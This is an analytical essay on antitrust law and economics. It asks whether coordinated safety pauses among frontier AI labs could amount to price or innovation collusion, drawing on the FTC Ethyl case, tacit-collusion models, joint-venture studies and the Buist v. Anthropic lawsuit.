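The companies made lead compounds that refiners added to petrol to prevent knocking, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Ethyl was the only American producer until Du Pont entered the market in 1948. PPG and Nalco followed in the 1960s. In 1974 Ethyl and Du Pont still had about 72% of sales between them, but the market was about to shrink because almost all new cars from 1975 required unleaded petrol. By 1980 demand had fallen by more than half.

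The FTC (1979) issued a complaint against all four producers. It challenged these practices:

- All four quoted only prices that included delivery, so rivals could compare a single figure without working out freight costs.
- Ethyl and Du Pont used most-favoured-customer clauses in their standard contracts, and Nalco used them in some of its contracts.
- The producers gave customers at least 30 days' notice of price increases. Ethyl and Du Pont often gave a few days more.
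- They announced price increases to the press.

Advance notice gave rivals time to follow a price increase, and gave the first producer time to withdraw it if they did not. The FTC did not allege that the producers had agreed to any of this. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not expressly require an agreement.

Pertschuk (1983), in *Opinion of the Commission*, argued that the FTC should not prohibit high parallel prices by themselves, because it would then have to judge which prices were reasonable, and fear of liability would deter firms from charging the most profitable price. But it could prohibit specific practices that promoted such prices and had no offsetting benefit for competition. The agency looked for a market prone to coordination and for evidence that competition had been weak. It pointed to uniform prices, stable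 market shares and profits well above the norm for the chemical industry.

The commissioners found, by three votes to one, that Ethyl and Du Pont had violated Section 5 by combining delivered prices, most-favoured-customer clauses and more than 30 days' notice. They found PPG and Nalco liable only for delivered pricing. Their order required Ethyl and Du Pont to drop the clauses, stop giving more than 30 days' notice, and let customers buy at a price that excluded delivery. It did not restrict the 30-day notices or press announcements.

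The companies appealed, and the federal appeals court in New York vacated the order in February 1984 in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* The court held that without at least a tacit agreement, the FTC had to show some sign of oppressive conduct. Either evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason could be enough.

The FTC had neither. Ethyl had introduced the practices when it was the only producer and had no rival to coordinate with. It began quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers asked for them, and its most-favoured-customer clause assured small refiners that it would not give large oil companies a better price. The court also thought the FTC had drawn arbitrary lines. The FTC treated thirty days' notice of a price increase as lawful but a few more days as unfair, although customers usually told rival producers about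 an increase within hours.

The court was not persuaded that the practices had reduced competition much, either. Nalco gave discounts on more than 80% of its sales and PPG on more than a third, while Ethyl and Du Pont competed through free equipment and other services. Of the 24 increases in list prices between 1974 and 1979, 20 followed announced increases in the price of lead.

The discounts are weaker evidence of competition than the court supposed. In Salop's model, a large producer with a most-favoured-customer clause keeps its price up while a rival discounts to selected customers, and the two still earn more together than under full competition. Nalco's discounts fit this pattern, but they also fit ordinary competition in a declining market, so they do not show that the FTC was right.

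Judge Lumbard agreed that the evidence was too weak, but would have left open how far Section 5 reaches. He noted that Section 5 may suit uncertain cases because under it the FTC can only order a company to change its future conduct, and can't seek criminal penalties or triple damages. Private claimants, such as the consumers in *Buist*, cannot sue under Section 5.

The ruling therefore left the FTC some power over practices that firms adopt independently, if it can prove an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of a legitimate reason. The labs cannot use Ethyl's historical defence, because they wrote their conditional commitments with existing rivals in mind, but they can offer safety reasons. OpenAI's reason for its provision is largely independent, since its safeguards protect the public less once a rival offers the same dangerous capability without them. Anthropic's conditional pause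 is harder to defend on these grounds because the company would act only if others did. Even so, the FTC would struggle to show that a promise that had not yet been triggered had reduced competition.

Both companies can more easily defend the delays they accepted without waiting for anyone. That could change if an internal memo had recommended announcing a delay to discourage rivals from training larger models, because the FTC would then have the evidence of purpose it lacked against Ethyl.

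## Whether safety cooperation among the labs could raise prices

Safety cooperation could raise the price of the most capable models, mainly because slower progress would make it easier for rival labs to keep prices up. It is much less likely to raise the price of ordinary AI services, because too many developers outside any pact can supply them. Prices could rise in either market without the labs discussing them. Much depends on conditions in the two markets and on whether firms that cooperate in research also compete less on products.

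### The most capable models and ordinary use

Only a few models may be good enough to run a long research project, but a company that wants to summarise its emails has a much wider choice. Labs that could charge more for the research might therefore have no power over the price of summarising emails.

About five companies compete at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their market shares depend on which products one counts, since a lab can lead in programming tools and trail in consumer chatbots. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) argues that current market shares are a poor guide to the effects of collaboration in a fast-moving industry. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, was asking the US antitrust agencies to treat AI research ventures more leniently. But the same uncertainty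 means that a group of collaborating labs with a small share today could control the best models next year.

The sellers of AI for ordinary use include developers that publish their models' weights. Any firm with suitable chips can run such a model and sell access to it, so even the developer cannot charge far more than the model costs to run. The American Conservative named three Chinese model families, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, as a challenge to the business of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

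Epoch AI puts the lag behind the frontier at about four months. If a pact stopped all improvement at the frontier, a developer four months behind that kept up its pace would catch up in four months. If the pact only halved the frontier's pace, catching up would take eight months. It might take longer, because some followers train on the leaders' outputs and would slow with them. Businesses also pay for reliability and security, which a capability index does not measure, and some will not use a Chinese model at any price.

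An invented example shows how a firm outside a pact can limit the members' profits. Five firms sell the same service at no running cost, and the price in pounds is 60 minus the number of units they sell in total. When all five compete, each sells 10 units at £10 and earns £100. Four of them then collude, while the fifth continues to maximise its own profit. The four cut their joint sales from 40 units to 20, the fifth doubles its sales to 20, and the price rises to £20. Customers pay twice as much per unit, but the four still earn £400 between them. The outsider's profit rises from £100 to £400.

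If the outsider joined, the five could charge £30 and together earn £900, compared with £500 under competition. Colluding firms and members of a safety pact therefore both have a strong reason to bring outsiders in. The American Conservative objected that Amodei's plan for coordination with China would remove one of the last sources of competition for the American labs. This may be the magazine's strongest economic point, but it applies equally to any effective international safety agreement.

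### What the standard checklist implies

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, is the usual starting point for assessing such a market. It shows how each market condition changes the critical discount factor from a baseline of 0.5 for two identical firms. The table applies this analysis to AI. Its entries are judgements, and "helps" means that a condition helps firms collude on price.

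| Condition | Most capable models | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of sellers** | Helps: about five, and fewer for the hardest tasks | Hinders: many developers and hosting firms |
| **Entry** | Helps: training is expensive, though followers are only months behind | Hinders: anyone with chips can run a published model |
| **Innovation** | Hinders strongly: new models soon displace old ones | Hinders less: older models are often good enough |
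| **Speed of price changes** | Helps: a lab can match a price cut within days | Helps, for the same reason |
| **Public price lists** | Help, but large customers may get private discounts | Help |
| **Growing demand** | Helps while entry is difficult | Hinders if it attracts more sellers |
| **Differences in cost and quality** | Hinder | Hinder less, because the products are more alike |
| **Shared investors and suppliers** | Help a little | Hardly matter, with so many other sellers |
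| **Large buyers** | Hinder | Hinder less, because many customers are small |

Having more sellers raises the critical discount factor, from 0.8 for five identical firms to 0.95 for twenty. The European Commission's merger decisions fit this pattern. In *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) found that the Commission rarely expected tacit collusion, and that when it did, the market mostly had two firms of similar size. But these decisions show only where officials thought collusion was likely, which may differ from where it happens.

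Ivaldi and colleagues argued that easy entry, infrequent interaction or rapid innovation can each make collusion unlikely, whatever the other conditions are. Easy entry largely rules out collusion for ordinary uses of AI. At the frontier, entry is hard and the labs can change prices daily, so rapid innovation is the main obstacle.

Demand growth partly offsets that obstacle, because it raises future profits relative to today's gain from cheating. Suppose an outside innovator has a one-in-three chance each period of wiping out the existing firms. Two of the report's formulas together imply that growth of 50% a period would exactly cancel this risk, so two firms could again collude at a discount factor of 0.5. But growth also attracts new sellers, which makes collusion harder where they can enter.

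Public price lists give labs only limited help in tracking each other's prices. Labs charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. If one model costs half as much per token as another but uses three times as many tokens to finish a job, the customer pays 50% more. A rival therefore has to work out how many tokens a job takes, as well as check the listed price. The lists could still help labs notice when a rival cuts its prices, as published prices apparently did for Danish concrete producers.

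The price of a fixed level of capability has been falling quickly, so labs could collude without raising any price. Suppose every lab charges £3 for a million tokens that cost £2 to produce, and better chips and software then halve that cost. Under competition the price might fall to £1.50. If every lab keeps charging £3, its profit per million tokens doubles from £1 to £2.

Cost differences make such an understanding harder to keep. Suppose customers will pay up to £10, one lab's cost is £2 and the other's is £4. If they split the market equally at £10, the cheaper lab gives up a large profit by not undercutting the other, and it could still make money in a price war by charging just under £4. It will keep to the split only if its discount factor is at least 0.67. Giving it 57% of the market lowers the minimum to 0.57, but the labs would then have to settle on that split without talking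 about it. A lab with a better model poses a similar problem, because it earns more from each customer it takes.

Ivaldi and colleagues also discuss mavericks, firms that reject terms the others would accept. Meta might be one, since Zuckerberg rejected a common slowdown. In their example, three firms try to collude and one is less patient than the others. If the two patient firms have a discount factor of 0.7, each needs at least 30% of the market to keep colluding, which leaves up to 40% for the maverick. With a 40% share, the maverick will cooperate only if its own discount factor is at least 0.6.

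A shortage of computing power could make tacit collusion easier or harder. A lab whose chips are already fully occupied gains little from cutting prices, because it can't serve many new customers, but for the same reason it can't do much to punish a rival that does. Abbott named electricity supply, grid connections and data centre construction as constraints on AI. These constraints can keep prices high even when the labs compete as hard as they can.

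Links between the companies may soften competition slightly. Google sells its own Gemini models and owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company owned 10% of a rival and took £100 million of profit from that rival by cutting prices, it would lose £10 million through its stake. Some labs also rent computing power from companies that sell competing models. Such a supplier could punish a lab with worse terms, though it also earns more when the lab's customers use more computing power.

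Large buyers can make collusion harder. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. A large, infrequent order makes undercutting rivals more tempting and delays their retaliation. A government could similarly award several years of AI work in a single contract, though it would risk depending on a supplier whose models fall behind.

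### How a slower race could steady prices

A pact to slow progress would make price collusion at the frontier easier, because rapid innovation is what most hinders it. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms, one of which may, in any period, make a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. If the chance of a breakthrough is ρ, the firms can collude on price only if their discount factor is at least 1/[2(1 − ρ)]. This threshold rises with ρ because each firm has less reason to protect future profits that a breakthrough may soon take away.

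Suppose both labs have a discount factor of 0.75. With a 40% chance of a breakthrough each period, collusion would require a discount factor of at least 0.83, so they could not collude. If they agreed to slow down and the chance fell to 10%, the minimum would drop to 0.56, and fear of starting a price war could then keep each lab from cutting its price. The agreement would cover only the pace of research, and the labs might not expect it to affect prices.

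A better model rarely drives a rival out of the market, and the lead changes often, so the effect is probably weaker than in these figures. A ceiling could also lower prices by making the labs' products more alike, as in the earlier example of quality competition. That example assumed that labs keep competing on price, which pacing could make less likely, because similar labs with stable positions find it easier to collude. The overall effect on prices is therefore uncertain and probably depends on how long the pact lasts. A two-month pause barely changes what labs expect to earn in future years, but permanent limits on the rate of progress might change it a lot.

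In 2003, Ivaldi and colleagues thought tacit collusion on research itself very unlikely because firms cannot easily observe one another's research, its results are uncertain, and retaliation takes a long time. They were writing about firms that kept their research private. Embedded evaluators and published training figures would make the labs' research much easier to observe, but they would not make its results more predictable or retaliation much quicker.

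### Contact in several markets

Firms that meet in more than one market may collude more easily, because cheating in one can cost them profits in all. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published the classic analysis in 1990, and Ivaldi and colleagues give a simple version. In their example, two firms are the only sellers in one market, where they can collude if their discount factor is at least 0.5. In a second market, which they share with a third firm, the minimum is 0.67.

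Suppose their discount factor is 0.62. The two firms could collude in the first market alone but not in the second alone. They can collude in both if they let the third firm have 38% of the second market, which is just enough to keep it from undercutting them. Each of the two keeps 31% of that market, and would also lose its half of the first market if it cheated. This works only if the discount factor is at least 0.6.

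If the same two identical firms were the only sellers in each of two markets, meeting in both would make no difference to whether they could collude. A firm that cheated would do so in both markets at once, which would double both its gain from cheating and its loss from being punished. Meeting in both markets helps firms collude only if they have more power to punish cheating in one market than they need there and can use the excess to deter cheating in the other.

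Safety cooperation would probably not help the frontier labs collude in the market for ordinary AI use. At a discount factor of 0.62, each outside firm would need 38% of the market to be willing to keep its prices high, so three would need 114%. The labs also compete in many other markets, including programming tools and business software, where there may be fewer outsiders.

Joint research can have a similar effect to a second market, since a firm that cheats on price also risks losing its place in the venture. Stephen Martin showed in the mid-1990s that this can make tacit collusion on prices easier to sustain. In the earlier example, a lab earns 10 by cheating, 5 by colluding and 2 under competition, so collusion lasts only if its discount factor is at least 0.625. If a joint venture is worth another 2 a period and rivals would expel a cheat, the minimum falls to 0.5. The threat of expulsion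 is more credible in a venture that shares computers or commercial research than in one that shares safety warnings.

Economic theory does not always predict that research cooperation raises prices. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* describes several models with different results. In one, firms use a venture to signal that they are willing to cooperate on prices. In another, sharing research makes collusion less stable if the firms develop a product jointly, because similar products make undercutting more rewarding. In a third, prices may fall.

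### What joint ventures did to competition

Most of the evidence comes from American research joint ventures. Since 1984, firms that register a venture with the government have received milder antitrust treatment, including the rule of reason and a limit on damages. Many members of these ventures compete with one another. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) used the register to examine whether members competed less in selling products.

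They had no data on prices, so they looked at market shares. In the invented example of five firms, the combined share of the four that colluded fell from 80% to 50%, because they cut their sales and the outsider expanded. If the four had used joint research to lower their costs instead, they would have sold more and gained share. A falling share should therefore mean that any collusion outweighed any gain in efficiency, and that customers were worse off.

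Duso and colleagues started with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. They matched 1,013 of the participating firms to company accounts and compared them with firms that had not joined a venture in the same industries. They measured the change in market share over the year of participation and the following two years, controlling for research spending, earlier market share and fixed differences between firms.

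| Type of participation | Estimated change in market share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Any venture** | +0.2, not statistically significant |
| **Ventures without direct competitors** | +3.4 |
| **Ventures with direct competitors** | −0.2, not statistically significant |
| **Small network of competitors** | +0.4, not statistically significant |
| **Medium network** | −0.9, weakly significant |
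| **Large network** | −2.8 |

A firm's network consists of all the competitors it meets across its ventures. Firms with large networks met 39% of their competitors on average and had an average market share of 16%, so a loss of 2.8 percentage points was about a sixth of their share. Duso and colleagues also tested whether poor management of large networks explained the loss. That is unlikely, because large networks of firms that did not compete with one another gained share.

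The estimates are imprecise. The standard error for large networks is about 1.35 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of 0.2 to 5.5 points. The gain of 3.4 points for ventures without competitors is less certain than the paper suggests, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The industry categories were broad, with a median of 34 firms each, and may have grouped together firms that did not compete. These figures come from the working paper version of the article that Duso and colleagues published in a journal in 2014.

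The study put the danger level at about 18% of a firm's direct competitors. If the frontier has five labs, each of the four that belong to the Frontier Model Forum meets three of its four competitors there, or 75%. This is a reason to watch the Forum, but the 18% figure comes from much larger industries and from ventures that mostly aimed to cut production costs. Labs that exchange jailbreaks learn less commercial information than firms in those ventures, and they would lose less if the others expelled them.

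Sovinsky used a different method, which began in joint work with Eric Helland. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it much easier for a cartel member to confess and avoid prosecution. A firm that reported a cartel before any investigation received automatic amnesty, which also protected its executives. Amnesty also became possible after an investigation had begun. Only the first firm to confess could avoid punishment completely. Applications for amnesty rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

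The change made collusion riskier without affecting the scientific value of joint research, so if firms joined ventures only for the research, the number joining should not have changed. Sovinsky examined ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 in three industries, controlling for research spending, firm size and other reasons to join. The probability that a firm joined a given venture fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in oil refining. A 41% fall would take a probability of 10% to 5.9%. An earlier version of *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* put the average drop at 30%.

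These figures do not mean that a third of the ventures were cartels. The size of the fall also varies widely with how one defines the market, from 21% to 90% for computers and semiconductors. Sovinsky chose industries with a history of antitrust suits, so the results may not apply to others. She acknowledged that registrations could have fallen for other reasons, although a 1993 law had extended the protection to joint production and should have encouraged more registrations.

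Honest firms may also have avoided ventures for fear that prosecutors would misread their meetings with competitors. Abbott argues that legal uncertainty deters useful collaboration in this way. If so, some of the fall that Sovinsky measured was in legitimate research rather than collusion. Her results are consistent with collusion, as she concludes, but they can't show how much there was or how it affected prices.

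The memory chip cartel shows why it is hard to tell whether joint research leads to price fixing. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $732 million in fines. A fifth company, Micron, confessed first and paid no criminal fine. Sovinsky notes that the convicted companies had taken part in research ventures, including the semiconductor consortium SEMATECH, to which Micron also belonged. But the same few companies dominated the industry, so they would have met in a research consortium and had the opportunity to fix prices even if neither the research nor the price fixing had led to the other.

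Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides whether the players may cooperate on research. Sigrid Suetens reported in 2008 that such cooperation made collusion on prices easier. This is the cleanest evidence that research cooperation can cause price collusion, but players in an experiment do not face prosecutors, new competitors or the risk of a dangerous accident.

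Cooperation may also reduce research directly. Banalestanol, Duso and colleagues found in a later working paper that joint venture members with similar technology spent less on research. They may have stopped duplicating one another's work, which would be a benefit, or they may have felt less pressure to innovate. If the labs spent less on safety tests after they started sharing results, either explanation could apply.

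Joint research seems to carry a real risk of weakening competition when it brings together a large part of an industry, and little risk when the members don't compete. But none of these studies examined a pact that limits its members' products, so they are better evidence about the side effects of regular contact through the Frontier Model Forum than about the effects of a capability ceiling, which would restrict competition directly.

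### The labs' conduct since September

Since Amodei's first essay, the labs' releases have not looked like those of a successful cartel. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models during the autumn. The labs had also been competing intensely for staff, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which described rivals attracting top engineers with salaries of eight or nine figures. Firms that expected to stop competing on research would have little reason to pay so much, although salaries agreed before September reflect earlier expectations.

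The labs' finances give them different reasons to slow down. According to The American Conservative, OpenAI's losses increased in the second quarter of 2026 because its costs grew faster than its revenue, which reached a record. A lab in that position would save money by training less, although financial pressure can also make a firm quicker to abandon a pact.

Anthropic has less need to save money. Karpf noted that it had reported two profitable quarters in a row, was leading the race and was preparing to go public. A leading lab gains from a pact that keeps its rivals behind. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions because he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale, and the company cited safety concerns, but The American Conservative suspected that OpenAI's losses were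 part of the reason.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model saves the company little money by itself. If the training run cost £600 million and the company borrowed at 10% a year, postponing it would save about £7 million in interest. The company would gain far more if its rivals delayed too, because its current model would then face weaker competition for another six weeks. An isolated delay is therefore poor evidence of collusion, but a series of matching delays would deserve a closer look.

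A lab might leave its list price unchanged because it expects rivals to do the same, because its data centres are full, or because the new model costs more to run than the old one. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what customers actually pay for comparable work and what that work costs the labs.

### Telling caution from collusion

After a serious accident, frightened labs and colluding labs could look the same from outside. Both would release fewer models at about the same time, and both might refuse to hold back unless their rivals did. In either case, their profits could rise because they were spending less on training. Both would also lose customers to developers outside the pact, so a genuine safety pause could be misidentified as a cartel using Duso and colleagues' market-share test, which is based on the assumption that firms cut output only to raise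 profits.

A widely reported accident or attack might also give colluding labs a shared signal to slow down and a true public explanation for doing so. Without that signal, each lab would have to guess when the others were ready. The labs could slow down out of caution at first, then continue because it proved profitable.

Some observations would favour one explanation over the other:

| Observation | More likely under caution | More likely under collusion |
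|---|---|---|
| **End of the slowdown** | Soon after the labs repair the fault | Long after the repair, or when an outsider starts to take customers |
| **Discounts on existing models** | Continue as before | Shrink at several labs |
| **Products that do not pose the danger** | Continue to improve | Slow down too |
| **Money saved on training** | Goes largely to security and safety research | Adds to profit |
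| **Differences between labs** | Labs with the same fault slow down most | All slow down by similar amounts |
| **Pay for researchers** | Rises for safety specialists | Stagnates as labs stop bidding for one another's staff |
| **Hidden training runs** | Rare even where inspection is weak | More common where inspection is weak |

Discounts on existing models are among the most useful evidence of whether safety cooperation has led to collusion on prices, because a safety reason for delaying a new model gives a lab no reason to charge more for the old one. A chip shortage might, and an investigator could check for this by looking at firms that run open-weight models on similar chips. If those firms' prices kept falling while the labs' prices stopped falling, a chip shortage would not explain the difference. However, the labs might have stopped cutting prices without colluding, if the delay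 left them with more customers for the old models than they could serve.

If the pause was selective, comparing products would help show whether it caused prices to fall more slowly. Suppose the prices of a fixed level of programming ability and a fixed level of translation quality had both been falling by 5% a month when the labs delayed models that are unusually good at breaking into computers. If programming prices then fall by only 2% a month while translation prices continue to fall by 5%, the pause explains the pattern well. If both slow to 2%, the labs may have started to compete less in general. The comparison fails if the labs pause all training, because better translation would then arrive later too.

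Hidden training runs are evidence about whether labs keep to a capability limit out of concern for safety. A lab that fears the risks would not want to exceed the limit in secret, just as a player in an assurance game prefers to cooperate if the others do. But a hidden run might only show that one lab was less worried than the rest, and the absence of hidden runs might only mean that good evaluators deterred them.

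A change in antitrust enforcement could provide a test like Sovinsky's. If prosecutors offered larger rewards for reporting price collusion, while clearly protecting talks about accidents, a joint pause motivated by safety should continue much as before. If the labs suddenly lost interest in pausing together, that would suggest that some of them had valued it for other reasons. The test would work only if the labs trusted the protection, because otherwise their lawyers might stop honest safety talks out of fear of prosecution.

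## How the law separates parallel restraint from agreement

A US court has to decide whether the labs agreed to a joint slowdown before it considers whether the slowdown harmed anyone. Two petrol stations that hold their prices at £1.50 because each watches the other's sign do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but their owners can go to prison if they agree on that price over the telephone, even though drivers pay the same in both cases.

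### Why tacit collusion is lawful

In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a new cinema in suburban Baltimore asked the main film distributors for first-run films, and all of them refused. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors. Each had its own reason to prefer city-centre cinemas, which drew on a much larger area. The Court said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of an agreement, even when firms knew what their rivals were doing.

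In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The cigarette maker Liggett claimed that a rival, Brown & Williamson, had sold cigarettes below cost to punish it for undercutting the industry's prices. Liggett lost because the Court did not think Brown & Williamson could reasonably expect to recover its losses through later tacit collusion. Like Stigler, the Court thought firms would find it hard to settle on terms and keep to them without talking.

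Donald Turner, a law professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the main practical reason for not prohibiting tacit collusion. He argued in 1962 that a court can order firms to stop meeting but cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price. Richard Posner, then also a law professor, replied in 1969 that a firm that keeps its price up because it expects others to do the same has in effect accepted an offer, and that courts could punish it, but the courts sided with Turner.

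Turner's problem would be worse for AI. A court that punished a lab for pausing after its rivals paused would in effect be telling the lab to keep training a model it might believe is dangerous.

### Inferring an agreement

Cartels rarely sign contracts, so courts let plaintiffs prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. Parallel conduct alone is not enough. Plaintiffs also need further evidence, known as plus factors, such as private contacts shortly before the firms acted, a sudden change in industry practice that nothing else explains, or conduct that would have cost a firm money if its rivals had not done the same.

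Some plus factors are much stronger evidence of an agreement than others. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the labs have an agreement, and then all of them pause after a widely reported accident. If they would do this 90% of the time with an agreement and 80% without one, the pauses raise the chance only to 11%. Suppose instead that the investigator finds a message in which one executive promises another not to start a training run before March. If such messages turn up in 30% of cases with an agreement and 1% of cases without one, the message raises the chance from 10% to 77%.

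Some federal courts give little weight to a motive to collude, because firms in any small industry have one. They are also wary of evidence that a firm would have lost money by acting alone, since that is often true of a price increase under tacit collusion. But such evidence could matter more for a pause. If Anthropic paused at the same time as its rivals, a plaintiff could quote its argument against pausing alone to suggest that it had received assurances from them. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack would help the labs respond, because OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of pausing without waiting for anyone else.

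Plaintiffs must overcome two obstacles before a trial. The Supreme Court set out the first in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), where subscribers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted the head of Qwest, one of the companies, as saying that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money "but that doesn't make it right". The Court still ruled that the case could not proceed, because plaintiffs must state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just facts consistent with one. The companies were former monopolists, and each had an obvious reason of its own to stay in its territory.

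After the parties have exchanged documents, the plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Posner, by then a judge, applied this test in 2015 to four mobile operators that had raised the price of text messages. In an email, a T-Mobile executive had called the increases collusive. Posner ruled for the operators because the executive could have meant tacit collusion, which is lawful.

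The federal appeals court that covers California has been similarly demanding. In 2022 it upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix of jointly restraining the supply of memory chips, even though the plaintiffs cited executives' public remarks about supply. That ruling is especially relevant to the AI labs because consumers have sued them in California, accusing them of restraining improvement.

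### Remarks to investors

Public statements can still help prove an agreement. In 2015, passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United, alleging that the airlines had limited seats to raise fares. They relied heavily on remarks about "capacity discipline" that executives had made at investor events and industry conferences. Southwest had planned to grow faster than the others that year. After analysts and other airlines criticised the plan, its chief executive told an industry meeting that the company would hold its growth to about 7%.

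In October 2016 a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss the case after considering the remarks together with the airlines' parallel conduct and the structure of the industry. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, without admitting liability. In 2023 the judge also refused to rule for Delta and United before a trial. Firms can therefore spend many years in court over remarks they made in public, though none of this establishes that the airlines had an agreement.

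Another airline case ended differently. In October 2008, the chief executive of AirTran told investors that the company was ready to charge for a passenger's first checked bag but was holding off because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and a judge let the case proceed, but the airlines won before trial and again on appeal in 2018. Delta had its own reasons for the fee. It had just merged with Northwest, which already charged one, and the two airlines needed a single policy.

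Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if other developers verifiably did so resembles AirTran's remark. Each company told its rivals how it would probably respond if one of them moved first. The AirTran case suggests that a court would look closely at why the first lab paused. A lab with dated records of an accident or a failed safety test would have a better defence than a lab whose only explanation was that it had read Anthropic's essay.

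### Invitations to collude

If one firm proposes collusion and its rival does not accept, Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement, but the FTC can still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It did so against Valassis, which had been in a price war with News America, the only other producer of the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers.

On a call with analysts in July 2004, Valassis's chief executive announced that the company would stop trying to win back market share. He described the prices it would offer and warned that it would return to aggressive pricing if News America kept pursuing its customers. The FTC alleged that he had revealed far more than analysts needed. Valassis settled in 2006 and promised not to issue invitations to collude.

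In 2010 the FTC settled a similar case with U-Haul, which rents out removal vans. The FTC alleged that U-Haul's chairman had told managers to contact a rival, Budget, about raising prices for one-way rentals. It also relied on a February 2008 earnings call in which he said that U-Haul would hold its higher prices for a while so that Budget could follow, and that he would tolerate a price difference of 3% to 5%.

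Amodei's first essay openly invited rivals to coordinate, but it contained little of this detail. He did not name a rate of progress, promise to hold Anthropic to it, or threaten to race if others refused. He also addressed governments and the public, who had their own reasons to want the information. He would have come much closer to the Valassis call by telling investors that Anthropic would release no new model before June if Google also waited, and would otherwise release one every month.

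Valassis and U-Haul settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory in either case. The Ethyl ruling would make the theory harder to apply to a company with a genuine safety reason for speaking. But the FTC would not have to show that any rival had accepted an invitation to collude, which is one of the hardest things to prove about the labs.

### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic* is the first known attempt to treat the pacing proposals as a cartel. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* described the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, but not Meta. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven loss).

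The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan quotes them describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". By their account, Amodei made the offer in his essay of 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also trace the coordination to the July staff letter. They rely on public statements and press reports, and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

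The plaintiffs object to the labs replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a lab slowing down on its own. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central claim that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

| Evidence | How the plaintiffs use it | What the labs can reply |
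|---|---|---|
| **July staff letter** | Coordination had already begun | It asked a government to act |
| **Amodei's essay** | An offer | It gave rivals no specific limit to accept |
| **Replies of 12 September** | Acceptance | Musk outlined no policy, and Hassabis endorsed a variation |
| **Remarks about a waiver** | The labs knew they were taking a legal risk | A company may ask for legal certainty before it acts |
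| **Lehane's statement** | Joint work was already under way | The work may have concerned safety methods only |

The labs have a good legal defense for the July letter. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government to act, even if they want it to restrict competition. This rule would not protect a private agreement the labs made while asking.

The waiver remarks are ambiguous. The plaintiffs point out that there is no waiver, Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency has compelled the labs to coordinate. They argue that the labs went ahead despite knowing the risk. But Amodei was asking for permission to hold certain conversations, which is some evidence that the labs had not yet held them. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption followed a sentence welcoming a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, quoted in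 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He was at least partly replying to the government and the public rather than accepting a rival's terms.

Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI had already been working with two rivals is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence. It shows private contact, which the subscribers in *Twombly* could not show. If a judge allows the case to proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the labs' notes of this work and search them for training plans.

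They also have a useful precedent in *Interstate Circuit*, a case about Texas cinemas and their film distributors. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, without any earlier agreement among themselves. However, the distributors had received specific demands and carried out many of them, whereas nobody can tell from the words "Dario is right" how much xAI had promised to slow down.

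The labs' later releases make it harder to argue that they carried out an agreement. An agreement can violate Section 1 even if the firms never carry it out, but private plaintiffs can recover damages only if the agreement injured them. The four subscribers sued six days after the alleged acceptance, when few users could have paid more than one monthly bill. For an injunction, the subscribers can rely on a threatened injury instead.

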